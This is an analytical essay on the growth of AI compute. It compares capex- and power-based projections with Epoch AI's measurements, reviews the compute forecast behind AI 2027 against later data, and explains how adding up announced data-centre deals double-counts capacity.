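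Power growth is known mainly for the biggest installations. For leading AI supercomputers, it doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, while performance doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, and Epoch AI finds that the record for compute has doubled every seven. The table compares the growth that each route predicts with the growth that Epoch measured:

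| What grew | Growth per year | Improvement in chips | Predicted growth in compute | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, with the long-run improvement | 1.7× | 1.3× per dollar | 2.2× | 2.5× (world sales per quarter) |
| Capex, with the improvement since 2023 | 1.7× | 1.49× per dollar | 2.5× | 2.5× (world sales per quarter) |
| Power of leading supercomputers | 2.0× | 1.33× per watt | 2.7× | 2.5× |
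| Power of the largest site | 2.3× | 1.33× per watt | 3.1× | 3.3× |

All four predictions are within about 12% of the measured rates. The second row matches exactly, but Epoch's 49% and the measured 2.5 both come from Epoch's data on chip sales, so that row tests only whether capex and chip revenue grew at similar rates. The power rows are better tests of the method, but they describe the largest installations, which can grow faster than the world total. Most published figures for the world's AI power start from chip sales, so they can't serve as an independent check on the sales data.

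Small differences in growth rates also compound. If two stocks start at the same size, one that grows 2.5-fold a year will be almost 50% larger after three years than one that grows 2.2-fold.

Capex measures what companies buy in a year, so its growth has to be compared with growth in annual sales, not in the total stock. In a May article, Epoch used 70% capex growth to forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would roughly triple in 2026, as it had in 2025. But if annual sales rise from 13 million H100e in 2025 to between 29 million and 33 million in 2026, the stock grows from 20 million to about 50 million, a factor of 2.4 to 2.6. Epoch later put growth in the year to mid-2026 at a factor of 2.6.

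A world growth rate also limits how long one company can outgrow everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, their compute would have to exceed it in about three and a half years.

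### The forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) and are now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. He attributed a factor of 1.35 a year to better chips and 1.65 to greater production. He thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production. He assumed that capacity for both would double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He also expected the leading developer, with OpenAI as his example, to raise its share of the world's compute from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

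| | Dean's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 7 million sold |
| World production in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Power for that stock | 15 GW | up to 30 GW |
| OpenAI's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9–1.1 million |
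| OpenAI's compute bill for 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 40 million sold by September, by extrapolation |

Dean's compute projections have held up well. His total for 2025 was only 10% below later estimates of chips sold, partly because his starting figure was too high, which offset some of his underestimate of that year's production. His projection for 2026 was about one quarter behind sales, or roughly on target if it counts chips in operation.

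Dean's price forecasts were less accurate. The forecast contains two series for the leading developer's compute costs, one in its section on compute use and a higher one in its section on finances. The higher one was almost exactly right for 2025, but both are too low for 2026. Dean assumed an average of 4 million H100e that year, so even $40 billion implies only $1.14 per H100e-hour, and rental prices rose instead of falling.

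Dean's power estimate is further off. Dean used 1,000 watts of data-centre power for an H100, while Epoch's figure for IT power alone is 1,453 watts. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that 15 million H100e needed "over 10 gigawatts", but this is probably the rated power of the chips alone, since 15 million times 700 watts is 10.5 gigawatts. Comparing it directly with Dean's estimate would hide the error. The error matters more by the end of 2027, when Dean projects 100 million H100e using 62 gigawatts. At the GB200's efficiency and a PUE of 1.2, they would need about 99 gigawatts. Nvidia's next generation should lower that figure, but Dean's projection already counts on it.

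#### The checks in the forecast

Dean made several checks of his own. He calculated that AI chips used about 3% of TSMC's advanced silicon capacity in 2023, which supports his view that silicon wasn't the limit. He also compared Nvidia's share of the compute sold in 2024, about 60%, with its share of the money spent on chips, 56% ($100 billion out of $180 billion). These shares don't have to match, because the price of compute varies. In Dean's table, Google paid $22,000 per H100e, thanks to its TPUs, while Microsoft paid $39,000.

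For power, he noted that AI would use 50 gigawatts in the United States in 2027, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Almost any forecast would pass this test, because it compares AI's use with total capacity even though the other 96.5% isn't spare. A comparison with the power that utilities and turbine makers could add by 2027 would have been much stricter.

Another check is to compare the forecast's totals with each other. Dean's spending figures include buildings and power equipment, while his cost per H100e covers only computing hardware, so subtracting the total hardware cost from spending gives the amount he allowed for construction. In 2025 that is $400 billion minus 11 million × $25,000, or $125 billion, for 6 gigawatts of added power. In 2027 it is $1 trillion minus 60 million × $15,000, or $100 billion, for 33 gigawatts, which is about $3 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's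 estimate of construction costs is equivalent to about $10 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which would bring the 2027 total to more than $1.2 trillion.

Dean's largest errors for individual companies came from relying on plans. xAI had announced about $30 billion of spending on servers for 2025, so he projected that it would add 1.3 million H100e to a 200,000-chip cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI had 615,000 H100e in total at the end of that year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Dean estimated 360,000 H100e, much of it from a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips that he described as recently added. Epoch's estimate for that date is 209,000 H100e, less than the cluster alone would have provided.

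### Announced and running capacity

Spending and power figures often come from the same announcement, so one can't be used to check the other. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the cost of building a complete site, but OpenAI may have calculated the total by multiplying such a cost by 30. The ratio shows that the company used a sensible price, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build the sites.

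The $1.4 trillion also measures something different from the later $600 billion. The $1.4 trillion appears to be the cost of developing 30 gigawatts, much of which partners would finance, while the $600 billion is what OpenAI expected to spend on compute by 2030. A company can rent a data centre for several years before its payments add up to the cost of building it. Tangermann nonetheless describes the $600 billion as less than half of what OpenAI originally promised.

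Adding up announcements causes a larger error, because each company in the supply chain can announce the same capacity. If a landlord builds a one-gigawatt campus, a chip maker supplies it, a cloud company runs it and a developer rents it, the total can include that gigawatt four times.

Adding up announced deals can count the same capacity more than once, as OpenAI's deals show. AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips for roughly 6 gigawatts (Fortune, 2025), OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026), and the cloud company TensorWave will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips (Dina, 2026). The three add up to about 16.5 gigawatts. But TensorWave's chips may be part of AMD's 6 gigawatts, and AMD's chips could go into the leased campus, so the deals may represent as little as 10 gigawatts of distinct capacity. An analyst can avoid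 this double counting by adding up only one kind of announcement, such as developers' leases.

Even a single company's total may include capacity that is only under contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI reached its 2029 target for the United States years early, with 3 of the 10 gigawatts contracted in the previous 90 days. The 10 gigawatts could not all have been running, because they would have cost $130 billion to $145 billion a year, and OpenAI was spending about $81 billion in total in 2026.

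Some announced capacity never gets built. The same article lists a rejected expansion of the Stargate site in Texas, a British project that OpenAI paused because of energy costs, and a Norwegian site that OpenAI dropped. Tangermann cites reporting by Bloomberg and Zitron that developers had delayed or cancelled about half of the US data centres due to open, a claim that SemiAnalysis disputes. OpenAI's spending offers a rough test for such delays. If half of its expected 2026 additions had slipped into 2027, its bill would have been $35 billion to $42 billion at the 2025 cost. The cash figures suggest a higher bill, though higher rents could also explain that.

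Satellite images avoid the double counting because a building appears only once, however many companies announce it. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Dividing the sites' compute by 44% would not give an independent world total, because calculating that percentage already requires an estimate of the total.
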